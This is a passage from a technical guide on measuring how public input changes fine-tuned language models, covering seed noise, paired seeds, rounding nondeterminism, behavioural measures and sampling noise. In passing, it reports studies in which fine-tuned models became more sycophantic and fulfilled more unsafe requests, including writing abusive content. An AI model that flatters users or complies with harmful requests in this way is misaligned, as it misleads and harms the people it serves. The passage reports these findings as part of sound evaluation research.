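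The seed mattered less relative to compression when the model trained on more, and more varied, speech. Across 30 combinations of speaker grouping and measure, seeds produced more spread than compression in 23 when the model trained on 460 hours, and in 6 when it trained on 960 hours. Quantity alone did not have a consistent effect. Going from 100 to 460 hours of similar speech increased the spread between seeds by a factor of 1.37, and training for three passes instead of one also increased it. A baseline from a small pilot may therefore be too wide or too narrow for the full experiment.

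The researchers used their baseline to derive a rule of thumb for comparing two runs. If one run has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and with no real effect it will exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$ only one time in twenty. They estimated $\sigma$ for the ethnicity gap at 0.108, so two models with one run each would have to differ by more than 0.30 to pass this threshold. Because the estimate comes from six runs, the right threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. By the same rule, two single runs in the Greek study would have to differ by about 12 points.

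### Which stages to reseed

A baseline includes noise only from the stages that the developer repeats with new seeds. In a test of public input, the developer should repeat every stage from the point where the input enters. With DPO on the public's ratings, this is one stage. With RLHF, the ratings enter when the developer trains the reward model, so both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows need new seeds. Fine-tuning done before the ratings enter can stay fixed, and the result then applies to models built from that checkpoint. In Constitutional AI, as explained earlier, each run should start from the constitution.

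Repeating only the reinforcement learning with one reward model does not capture the variation from training the reward model. If that reward model happens to give long answers higher scores, every run trained with it will tend toward long answers, and averaging over more runs will not remove this tendency.

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught a model new facts, trained it to judge whether it could answer a question, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its judgments and answers together. They scored the judgments by AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher confidence score than one it can't. The standard deviation of AUROC was 0.009 across four runs that repeated the first two stages, and 0.003 across three runs that repeated only the reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint.

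With so few runs, a threefold difference in spread could itself be chance. The greater concern is that all three final runs started from the same checkpoint, the highest-scoring of four produced by separate runs of the early stages. It answered 69.9 percent of the test questions correctly, while the other three scored between 66.5 and 67.0 percent. Fu and colleagues state that the smaller spread depends on this shared start and does not measure variation in the whole procedure.

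Partial reseeding is most misleading when each arm has its own starting point. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on input set A and another on input set B, then does five reinforcement-learning runs with each. The runs within an arm may give very similar results because they share a reward model, so even a small gap between arms will look far larger than the noise. But the gap could come entirely from chance differences between the two reward models. In effect, the experiment has one run per arm. In Fu and colleagues' data, two starting checkpoints differed by as much as 0.020 in AUROC, more than six times the standard deviation of the final runs.

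In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the same data with five different seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard set of answer comparisons. Across seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but the standard deviation was 7.2 points in the category that tests how a reward model handles answers of similar quality. If two publics disagree mainly about such answers, this variation may make their effect on the reward model hard to see.

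In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) scored the same answers with ten reward models, and the variance of the ten scores for a given answer ranged from 3 to 14. The gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer also varied across models, so the models differed by more than a constant offset. These figures are hard to apply elsewhere. To save computing time, the researchers trained one model part of the way, froze it and attached ten separate output layers, which leaves out most of what would differ between ten separately trained models. But they trained the output layers for only half a pass through the data, so some of the differences may have been left over from the random starting values.

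The reinforcement learning was noisy too. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 eighty times, using the average score of their ten-part reward model as the reward, and then scored the results with a larger reward model. About 29 percent of the trained models scored below the model they had started from.

It also helps to list what the seed controls. Ginjala and colleagues started every run from the same trained weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With dropout off, 78 percent of the spread in their main measure remained, which suggests that data order was the main source. Many LoRA experiments also draw new starting values, and reinforcement learning samples new answers during training. A script that passes the seed to only one of these will produce a baseline that understates how much runs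 differ.

Melikidze and colleagues also measured how much variation hardware adds when the seed stays the same. Across five DPO runs with seed 42, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, about the same as the 0.3 points across five different seeds. Rounding differences in parallel hardware may therefore explain nearly all the variation for DPO in their setup. The seed mattered more for their reward model, where fixing it reduced the standard deviation from 1.1 points to 0.4, and from 7.2 to 0.8 for answers of similar quality.

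### Spreads measured in preference training

Several studies from 2026 report how much results vary across seeds in preference training. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results from three seeds each for ordinary DPO and a new variant. Melikidze and colleagues also tested IPO and SimPO, which use the same kind of preference pairs as DPO but different training formulas. Liu and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to a prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. The table gives standard deviations in points out of 100.

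| Study | Training | Seeds | Measure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO and a variant | 3 | Benchmark scores | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | DPO | 5 | Average of four benchmarks | 0.3 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | IPO | 5 | Average of four benchmarks | 1.1 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | SimPO | 5 | Average of four benchmarks | 1.5 |
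| Liu and colleagues | Supervised, then DPO | 3 | Agreement with Democrats over Republicans | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Supervised, then GRPO | 3 | Agreement with Democrats over Republicans | 2.5 to 6.4 |

These are mostly far smaller than the 4.4 points in the Greek study, so preference training can be quite repeatable. But four of the six rows are benchmark scores, and averaging over many questions hides variation between groups of questions. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs of KTO, a method that learns from answers labeled good or bad. The runs scored 47.8 and 50.3 percent overall, 35.0 and 41.5 percent on problems with four events to work out, and the same as each other on problems with six. Itzhak and colleagues similarly found that their measures of cognitive bias varied more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. Some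 biases were nearly absent with one seed and strong with another.

Published spreads also do not always describe the same quantity. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that DPO improved a score by 0.089 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. That standard deviation describes how much the improvement varied from seed to seed, and the final scores could vary more or less. It would therefore be the wrong number for comparing models that do not share seeds.

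Of these experiments, Liu and colleagues' comes closest to testing public input, and it found a large effect of opinion. After supervised training on a mixture with 40 percent Democratic answers, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B matched the Democratic majority in 26 percent of the cases where its answer matched one party's majority. With 60 percent Democratic answers, it did so in 72 percent. The standard deviation between seeds for this model and method was 4.2 points, so the 46-point gap is nearly eight times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in seed. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed in five times as many general knowledge questions.

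Real public input would probably have a weaker effect. The researchers trained the models directly on answers to about 100 survey questions, then tested them on the same questions in different words. The opinion mixture had a smaller effect on new questions, and the researchers did not measure how much those results varied between seeds. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the direction of the effect, so the models had also partly learned to favor certain option numbers.

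The amount of noise may also depend on how far training moves the model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, Melikidze and colleagues found that DPO raised the score by 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between seeds. SimPO and IPO raised it by 27.3 and 30.4 points, each with a standard deviation of 3.6. In the GPT-2 experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, an arm's five runs also differed more when its average score moved further in either direction.

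If this pattern holds for public input, a baseline from the unchanged arm alone could understate the noise in an arm whose input changes the model more. The developer should train the changed arm with several seeds too, and report its spread separately before combining the two arms.

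## Whether to use the same seeds in both arms

After measuring the seed baseline on input set A, a developer can train the models for input set B with new seeds or the same ones. Reusing the seeds gives a paired design, in which each run on A is matched with the run on B that has the same seed. The hope is that a seed that happens to produce a cautious model on A will also do so on B, so that subtracting one score from the other cancels the seed's effect.

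People also fix seeds to make a run repeatable, which can work even across machines. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a language model with 163 million parameters twice with the same seed, on different rented machines more than a month apart, and the weights were identical to the last bit. But both runs used the same data. Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee that training noise will affect runs on different data in the same way.

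If training is perfectly repeatable and a developer keeps the same seed and changes only the public's input, any difference between the two models must come from the new input. But correcting a typo in one training example might have changed the score just as much. The developer can't tell from one pair of runs whether what people said mattered, or whether any small change would have had the same effect.

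### Why the same seed does not bring the same luck

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but not what the program uses each number for. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two learning programs that share a seed but have networks of different sizes. The larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights, so the two programs set up their training environments from different points in the sequence and learn from very different data. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in epidemic simulations, where one extra infection changes which random numbers all later events receive.

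In fine-tuning, this is most likely to happen when the program shuffles the examples. If arm A has 10,000 examples and arm B has 9,999, the same seed will usually put them in unrelated orders. Fixing the order by hand only partly helps. Deleting the fifth example moves every later example up a place, which changes the batch it was in (the group of examples used for one weight update) and every batch after it. Different batches give different gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights), so every later update starts from different weights.

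Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how far such small differences grow. They copied an image classifier, altered one copy very slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach separate solutions, meaning a network with weights partway between the two did worse than either. The same kind of change had much less effect when made just 0.5 percent of the way through training.

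Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, and Kwok and colleagues found that such networks were generally far more stable, which is encouraging for pairing. But stability varied a lot between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it. Of three BERT checkpoints, the one with the most pretraining was the least stable on two of five tasks. The researchers saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on math problems.

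In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on tables of records, such as credit applications, and found slightly altered versions of the records that reversed a network's decision. They then retrained 100 times with the same starting weights, leaving out one random record each time, and another 100 times on all the records with new starting weights. Their settings made the hardware repeat its arithmetic exactly.

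The results depended on how the researchers searched for the altered records. With one search method, leaving out one training record changed the decision in 48 percent of cases on a fetal heart-monitoring dataset, compared with 49 percent for new starting weights. On Taiwanese credit data, the figures were 27 and 72 percent. With another method, which widened the search step by step until the decision flipped, they were 4 and 9 percent on the heart data and 4 and 24 percent on the credit data. Even these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary records, because the search targets records that only just cross the boundary between two decisions. Many individual reversals could also cancel out in an average score. Still, networks with the same starting weights often made different decisions when their training data differed by a single record.

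### Rounding errors during training

Runs can also differ when both the seed and the data are the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, because the format has no 257 and rounds it down each time, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order on each run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two further causes: software that automatically selects among algorithms for the same calculation, and atomic operations, which let parallel processes update the same number in no fixed order.

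Higher precision reduces rounding differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which two orders of addition produce different answers in BF16 but the same answer in the 32-bit format FP32. However, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which higher precision reduced the differences between repeated training runs without removing them. During training, each rounding difference enters the weights and can grow, as the single altered weight did in Kwok and colleagues' experiment.

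Developers can tell the software to use only operations that give the same result every time. Thomas didn't need these settings for the two identical models, but had needed them in another project to make the fine-tuning of a Qwen model repeatable. The settings are useful for finding bugs, since a run that should repeat and doesn't has something wrong with it. They help much less when comparing arms, because new training data changes the weights far more than rounding does.

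### How much pairing can save

The benefit of pairing depends on $r$, the correlation between the scores of paired runs. If both arms have a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, the average difference over $n$ pairs has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}.$$

If the runs are unrelated, $r$ is 0 and the variance is $2s^2/n$. If the seed moved both partners' scores by the same amount, $r$ would be 1 and the noise would cancel completely. According to Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, pairing reduces the variance as much as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-r)$, which is twice as many runs at $r = 0.5$ and ten times as many at $r = 0.9$.

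However, a paired analysis has less information about the noise. With five runs per arm, it estimates the spread from five differences and has 4 degrees of freedom, while an unpaired analysis uses all ten scores and has 8. A 95 percent t interval is the estimate plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier, which is 2.78 with 4 degrees of freedom and 2.31 with 8. Under the table's assumptions that $s$ is 3 points and $n$ is 5, the unpaired interval for unrelated runs would be the estimate plus or minus 4.4 points.

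| Correlation $r$ | Standard error | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | ± 5.3 |
| 0.31 | 1.58 | ± 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | ± 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | ± 1.7 |

Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if $r$ exceeds about 0.31. The threshold is about 0.58 with three pairs and 0.14 with ten. Sharma writes that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero. That is true of the variance, but with only a few runs, pairing at zero correlation widens the interval. A negative correlation would widen it further, because paired differences would be noisier than unpaired ones.

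Sharma's own experiment is an especially favorable case for pairing. It simulates an economy in which a government learns to set taxes, and compares versions with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds for each. Correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's goal. In one setting, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for this reduction ran from 0.027 to 0.052, while the unpaired interval ran from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018.

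Sharma suggests that the seed steers the government toward one of a few tax regimes, and that basic income only adjusts the regime it settles on. Something similar might happen in fine-tuning. In the Greek study, one seed in three produced a model that often answered "unknown" to true statements. Pairing would remove most of the noise if that seed failed under both input sets, but none of it if the failure moved to another seed when the data changed.

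*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends training both versions of a model with each seed. It predicts a positive correlation between the two versions' scores because both do better on easy splits of the data and worse on hard ones. That reason does not apply to a test of public input in which every model answers the same prompts, so any correlation there has to come from training.

### Estimating the correlation

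A developer can estimate $r$ from the paired scores. Suppose five pairs of runs give these invented percentages of balanced answers:

| Seed | Arm A | Arm B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 2 | 63 | 66 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 66 | 1 |
| 4 | 58 | 61 | 3 |
| 5 | 64 | 68 | 4 |

The correlation follows from three standard deviations, those of arm A, arm B and the differences:

$$r = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - s_D^2}{2\,s_A s_B} = \frac{8.5 + 7.0 - 1.5}{2 \times 2.92 \times 2.65} \approx 0.91.$$

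The average difference is 3 points. Its paired interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5 and its unpaired interval from −1.1 to 7.1, so the result is significant only in the paired analysis. It is therefore important to choose the analysis before seeing the scores. But five pairs are too few to estimate $r$ precisely. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95 percent interval around an estimate of 0.91 runs from 0.13 to 0.99, so even an estimate that high doesn't establish that $r$ is above 0.31. Combining estimates from several comparisons, such as the placebo arm and the reversed arm, would help narrow the interval.

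The developer can also check whether pairing could help by repeating a few runs with the same seed and data, then comparing their spread with the spread across different seeds. If the repeats vary nearly as much, the seed controls very little of the run-to-run variation, and paired runs on different data can't correlate strongly either. One minus the ratio of the same-seed variance to the different-seed variance is a rough upper limit on $r$. In the DPO runs of Melikidze and colleagues, repeats with one seed varied about as much as runs with different seeds, so sharing seeds would probably not have helped. For their reward models, the limit is about 0.87.

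### What sharing has gained in practice

Two studies measured how much scores vary when only some of the randomness changes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter language model from scratch five times for each kind of change and recorded its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators and scored how closely the statistics of the generated images matched those of real ones. Training these generators also adds random noise to the images at every step.

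| What changed between runs | Standard deviation, Kim and colleagues | Standard deviation, Dufour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.0082 | 0.438 |
| Only the added noise | does not apply | 0.336 |
| Only the starting weights | 0.0076 | 0.294 |
| Only the order of the data | 0.0072 | 0.221 |
| Only rounding | not measured | 0.047 |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, changing one source of randomness produced nearly the full spread. Changing only the order left 77 percent of the variance, which implies a correlation of only about 0.23 between runs with the same starting weights and different orders. For runs with the same order and different starting weights, the correlation would be about 0.14. Neither correlation is high enough to make pairing worthwhile with five pairs. Both estimates are loose, because with five runs per condition the true ratio of two variances could be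 almost ten times higher or lower than the observed one.

The same calculation for the image generators gives a correlation of about 0.75 between runs that differ only in the order of the data, so pairing would have helped a great deal there. In the 24 runs that differed only in rounding, the final weights were typically 5 to 6 percent apart, but the scores barely differed. Two networks' weights can therefore diverge while their average behavior stays much the same, so the divergence Kwok and colleagues measured doesn't rule out a high correlation between scores.

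Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives another reason to expect different answers from different setups. Earlier research had found that changing one bit in a network's starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs as a new seed. Jordan reproduced this, but found that it depended on how long training lasted. Thomas's small model, by contrast, varied less when only part of the randomness changed. The standard deviation, calculated from the losses in the post, was 0.019 with a new seed for the whole run, 0.009 with new starting weights only, and 0.006 with new randomness only after the start. Thomas gives larger figures for the last two because he left out the division by the number of runs. With only three runs of each kind, the comparison is suggestive at best.

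The most direct comparison comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the institute's seed and data order but replaced about 0.2 percent of the data positions with documents of their own. Each document had a partner of similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went into training. They compared this run with the institute's original run, whose data differed only at the replaced positions. A second official run used the original data in a different order.

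The researchers measured how much more the trained-on documents had gained in probability than their partners, relative to each comparison run. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability) with both the twin and the differently ordered run. A trained-on document scored higher than a held-out one 76.7 percent of the time with the twin and 74.5 percent with the other run. Detecting that the model had trained on a collection would take 13 pairs of documents with the twin and 14 with the other run. Matching the data order exactly therefore helped very little.

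This result transfers only partly to behavioral scores. The same models scored both documents in each pair, so anything that made a model rate all documents as more probable cancelled out, whichever comparison run the researchers used. A refusal rate isn't compared with a second score from the same model, so such shifts don't cancel. There was also little seed noise to remove, since the two official runs differed by 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075, on text that neither had trained on. The held-out partners' scores rose by 0.0243 on average in the retrained model, mostly because it had trained on similar documents, though Banaei and colleagues can't separate out the effect of hardware differences.

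### What to share, and why one seed is not enough

Sharing randomness costs almost nothing in computing time. If $r$ is zero or positive, it also can't make the true variance larger, and an unpaired analysis of paired runs is merely cautious. It therefore makes sense to share what is easy to share without counting on a benefit:

1. The starting checkpoint, saved before the public's input enters training. With LoRA, this includes the random starting matrix, which the developer can save to a file and load in both arms.
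2. The order of the unchanged examples. Banaei and colleagues substituted documents in place, so everything else kept its position. With reversed votes, the developer can swap the preferred and rejected answers where they stand. With removed participants, replacement examples can fill the empty positions.
3. Separate random generators for the starting weights, the shuffling, dropout and the sampling of answers, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises. An extra draw in one part of the program then leaves the others alone.

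If the two input sets have to differ in size, the developer can calculate each example's place in the order from the seed and the example's ID, so that removing one example doesn't change the relative order of the rest. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* uses the same idea in simulations, tying each random number to a particular event instead of to a place in a sequence.

Sharing seeds will probably help least when models write their own training data. In Constitutional AI and in reinforcement learning, a different word early in an answer changes the text sampled after it, so the two arms soon train on different text even if they started with the same prompts and seed.

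Using the same seeds in both arms can be combined with the advice of Bouthillier and colleagues to randomize as many sources of variation as possible, most simply by not setting seeds. The two models in a pair share their starting weights and data order, but each new pair gets fresh ones, so the experiment still covers the range of random variation in training. The starting checkpoint is an exception, since it usually stays the same for every pair.

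A developer who trains only one pair, as Huang and colleagues did with their two constitutions, can't tell how much the difference would vary across seeds. If each run has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 points when $r$ is 0 and 1.3 points when $r$ is 0.9, but one pair isn't enough to estimate $r$. The effect of the input may also depend on the seed. In the invented scores above, the difference was 1 point with seed 3 and 4 points with seed 5, so a developer who had trained only one of those pairs could have underestimated or overestimated the average effect of 3 points. With several pairs, the developer can measure this variation and include it in the analysis, for instance with the paired form of the Multi-Bootstrap.

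## Choosing behavioral measures and controlling sampling and grading noise

A developer gets scores like the invented percentages of balanced answers above by choosing prompts, collecting responses from each model and having a grader decide which responses are balanced. Mistakes in these steps can hide a real effect of public input or create a false one, and training more models won't fix them.

### What makes a measure suitable

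The first requirement for a behavioral measure is that the change in public input predicts which way its score will move. For example, votes for balanced political answers predict very little about scores on a general helpfulness test, so a change in those scores would be hard to attribute to the votes.

The measure should also leave room for scores to rise or fall. If models already refuse 99 percent of requests for bomb-making instructions, input from a public that wants more caution can raise that figure by at most one percentage point. Scores near zero have the same problem, and they also make noise hard to judge. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) measures variation between repeated runs in two ways, one of them relative to the score. The ratio of the relative measure to the other was about a hundred times larger for scores below 0.05 than for scores in the middle range. A developer can avoid most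 of these problems by testing the arm A models first and keeping measures on which they score between, say, 20 and 80 percent.

Noise also differs between measures, as it did in the Greek study. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested measures of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features. It ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the seed. The standard deviation was at most 0.3 percent of the average for some measures and 16 to 39 percent for another. It then calculated, for each measure, the smallest difference between two single scores that would be reliable. A developer can do the same for behavioral measures using the seed baseline and the 2.77σ rule.

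What matters is the size of the noise relative to the expected effect. *Signal and Noise* (2025) judges benchmarks by a ratio of this kind, and takes as its signal the largest gap between any two models of similar training cost, relative to their average score. That signal would be wrong for a test of public input, because a math benchmark can separate models very well although no vote would change it. A better choice is the gap between the amplified and reversed arms, divided by the standard deviation between seeds:

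$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\bar{Y}_{\text{amplified}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{reversed}}|}{s_{\text{seed}}}.$$

The developer should calculate this before looking at the main comparison. Choosing the measure with the largest gap between A and B would often mean choosing the one where noise happened to widen the gap most, and testing many measures requires a statistical correction.

Finally, the grader has to answer the question reliably. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test in which AI systems design DNA constructs, a second language model regraded 387 attempts. It agreed with the original verdict 99.3 percent of the time on tasks with experimental records, but only 84.4 percent on construction tasks. Graders of chatbot behavior will probably also agree more on questions they can answer by pointing to a passage in the response than on questions about its general tone.

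### From one principle to a score

Suppose the public votes for the statement "AI should explain the main arguments on both sides of political questions." In arm A, the developer trains the model on a principle that says this. In arm B, the developer reverses the votes and writes the opposite principle, which favors answers that argue for one side.

The developer writes 200 political questions before seeing any responses. Half lean one way ("Why is rent control a good idea?") and half lean the other ("Why does rent control fail?"), so that a model's political leaning doesn't determine its score. None of the questions appear in the training data. None ask for both sides, because nearly every model would comply and score near the maximum.

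The grader answers yes or no to whether each response gives at least one argument for each side and whether it avoids endorsing either. A response counts as balanced only if both answers are yes. Refusals count as not balanced, but the developer also reports them separately, because otherwise an arm that refused more often would look more one-sided than it was.

The experiment also needs a control measure, which should stay the same. Correct answers to easy factual questions would be a poor choice, because a score of 99 percent in both arms shows only that the questions were easy. The control should have room to move and roughly as much noise as the main measure. The developer might ask for 200 recipes and count how many mention a substitute for an ingredient. With invented pilot scores, the full plan looks like this:

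| | Main measure | Control measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 slanted political questions | 200 recipe requests |
| What counts | Arguments for both sides, no endorsement | At least one substitute ingredient |
| Pilot score in arm A | 55% | 40% |
| Prediction for arm B | Lower | No change |

If the main score falls and the control score doesn't, the result fits the prediction. If both fall, the cause is more likely a general change, such as shorter answers, which have less room for a second argument or a substitute ingredient.

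A scale is an alternative to yes-or-no questions. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The participants talked with four models, two of which the researchers had fine-tuned on ratings from the earlier study. A language model then scored the responses from 1 to 10 on four traits, each with a written definition. Separate gradings agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation above 0.88 for every trait. (This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, and its maximum is 1.)

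One of the traits, opinionatedness, is close to the opposite of balance. The fine-tuned models scored 0.11 points lower on it than the other models, but 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). A developer who measured only the trait the public had asked about could miss this much larger side effect. However, each participant used the same two kinds of fine-tuned model, with no repeats across training seeds, so the p-value of 0.002 for opinionatedness doesn't rule out that the 0.11 difference came from training noise.

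### Average scores and individual answers

Two models can have the same average score and still answer many questions differently. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with two models, fine-tuned with different seeds, that are both 60 percent accurate but give the same answer to only 20 percent of the questions. That is the smallest possible overlap if each answer is either right or wrong. Each model is wrong on 40 percent of the questions, so if they are never wrong on the same one, both are right on the remaining 20 percent.

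They measure agreement with what they call consistency, the share of $N$ questions on which models $A$ and $B$ give the same answer:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i^A = y_i^B].$$

Each question adds 1 to the sum when the two models' answers match and 0 when they don't. A stricter version, correct-consistency, counts only the questions that both models answer correctly.

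Bui and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model mostly used for classification, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05 percent with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two seeds gave different answers to 5.2 percent of the questions on average. Their accuracy stayed similar because each model was right on about half of the questions they disagreed on. On a task about word meanings, the standard deviation was 2.83 points and two seeds disagreed on 21 percent of the items. These rates may not apply to chatbots, but a developer shouldn't infer from stable average accuracy that individual answers are stable too.

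Comparing the arms' answers prompt by prompt can reveal changes that the average hides. If arm B became more balanced on gun laws and less balanced on taxes, the overall percentage of balanced answers might stay the same. But if the two arms gave different kinds of answer to 15 percent of prompts, that alone wouldn't show that the public input had an effect, since two seeds in arm A might differ on 14 percent. The developer needs to compare the average agreement between arms with the average agreement between seeds within each arm.

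Random sampling of responses lowers agreement too. If a model gives a balanced answer to a prompt 70 percent of the time, two of its responses will match only 58 percent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). For each prompt, it is therefore better to collect several responses from each model and compare the share that are balanced.

### Sampling several responses

Collecting several responses also makes the average score more precise. If a model answers prompt $i$ in a balanced way with probability $p_i$, and the developer collects $K$ independent responses to each of $N$ prompts, the variance of its average score from sampling is

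$$\frac{1}{N^2 K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

The standard deviation is largest when every $p_i$ is 0.5. In that case, it is 3.5 percentage points for 200 prompts with one response each, and 1.6 with five responses each.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured sampling noise and training noise in the same safety test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each of two general datasets of instructions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, for five passes through the data, and saved the model after each pass. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests, on topics from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, and counted how many the models fulfilled.

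Testing the same fine-tuned model five times at temperature 0.7 gave visibly different scores. Given the same request for insults aimed at Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one sample and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. The original models' scores varied less, so sampling error measured before fine-tuning may underestimate the error afterward.

Comparing different seeds at the same temperature adds training noise to this sampling noise. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one collection, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, and five scores with that much noise would typically span less than 5 points, so training probably contributed to the 9-point range. Some of the range may also be luck, because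 it was the widest among many settings.

Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every combination, although the training data contained nothing harmful. A test of public input should therefore compare the two arms with each other rather than with the starting model. A developer who compared arm B only with the starting model might blame public input for a loss of safety that any fine-tuning would have caused.

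When Fraser and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, probably because of ten prompts about promoting political beliefs. They finished the experiment without those prompts. Tests of public input often include political questions, and if a provider blocks some of these questions, the developer has to drop the same ones from both arms.

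### What temperature zero removes

Temperature 0 removes the random draw between tokens, which makes scores more repeatable but discards information about how likely each answer was. Suppose a model will either endorse a policy or describe both sides, depending on its first few words. At temperature 0, its answer stays the same if training raises the probability of the balanced opening from 55 to 95 percent, but switches from endorsing the policy to describing both sides if the probability rises from 49 to 51 percent.

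Temperature can also change the average. The fine-tuned Llama models in Fraser and colleagues' study were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. If users will get sampled answers, the main measurement should use the same sampling settings as the deployed model.

A model running on a server may give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports giving a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City."

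The responses differed because the number of requests the server handled together varied. Servers process requests in batches to work quickly, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. As with training, a different order can change the rounding, and a tiny difference can change the choice between two nearly equally likely tokens. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the person sending the request can't control. When Thinking Machines used software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test, generating 1,000 shorter responses with this software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

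Outputs can differ for reasons other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and still found differences when the server reused stored calculations from earlier text. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

Long answers give small numerical differences more chances to grow. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With BF16 arithmetic, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 math competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. FP32 arithmetic removed the variation on the competition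 and nearly all of it on the larger set.

Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several responses at a temperature above zero and reporting the average, or using FP32 for a single run at temperature 0. Sampling several responses is usually better for measuring the effect of public input, because it also captures changes in probability that don't alter the output at temperature 0. However, *Beyond Reproducibility* found that rounding can still significantly affect sampled text, though less so for short answers and for models that put nearly all the probability on one token at each step.

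The developer should therefore run both arms on the same hardware and software, with the same precision, and mix their requests in random order. If arm A ran on a quiet night and arm B on a busy afternoon, server load would differ systematically between them.

### Random and systematic grading errors

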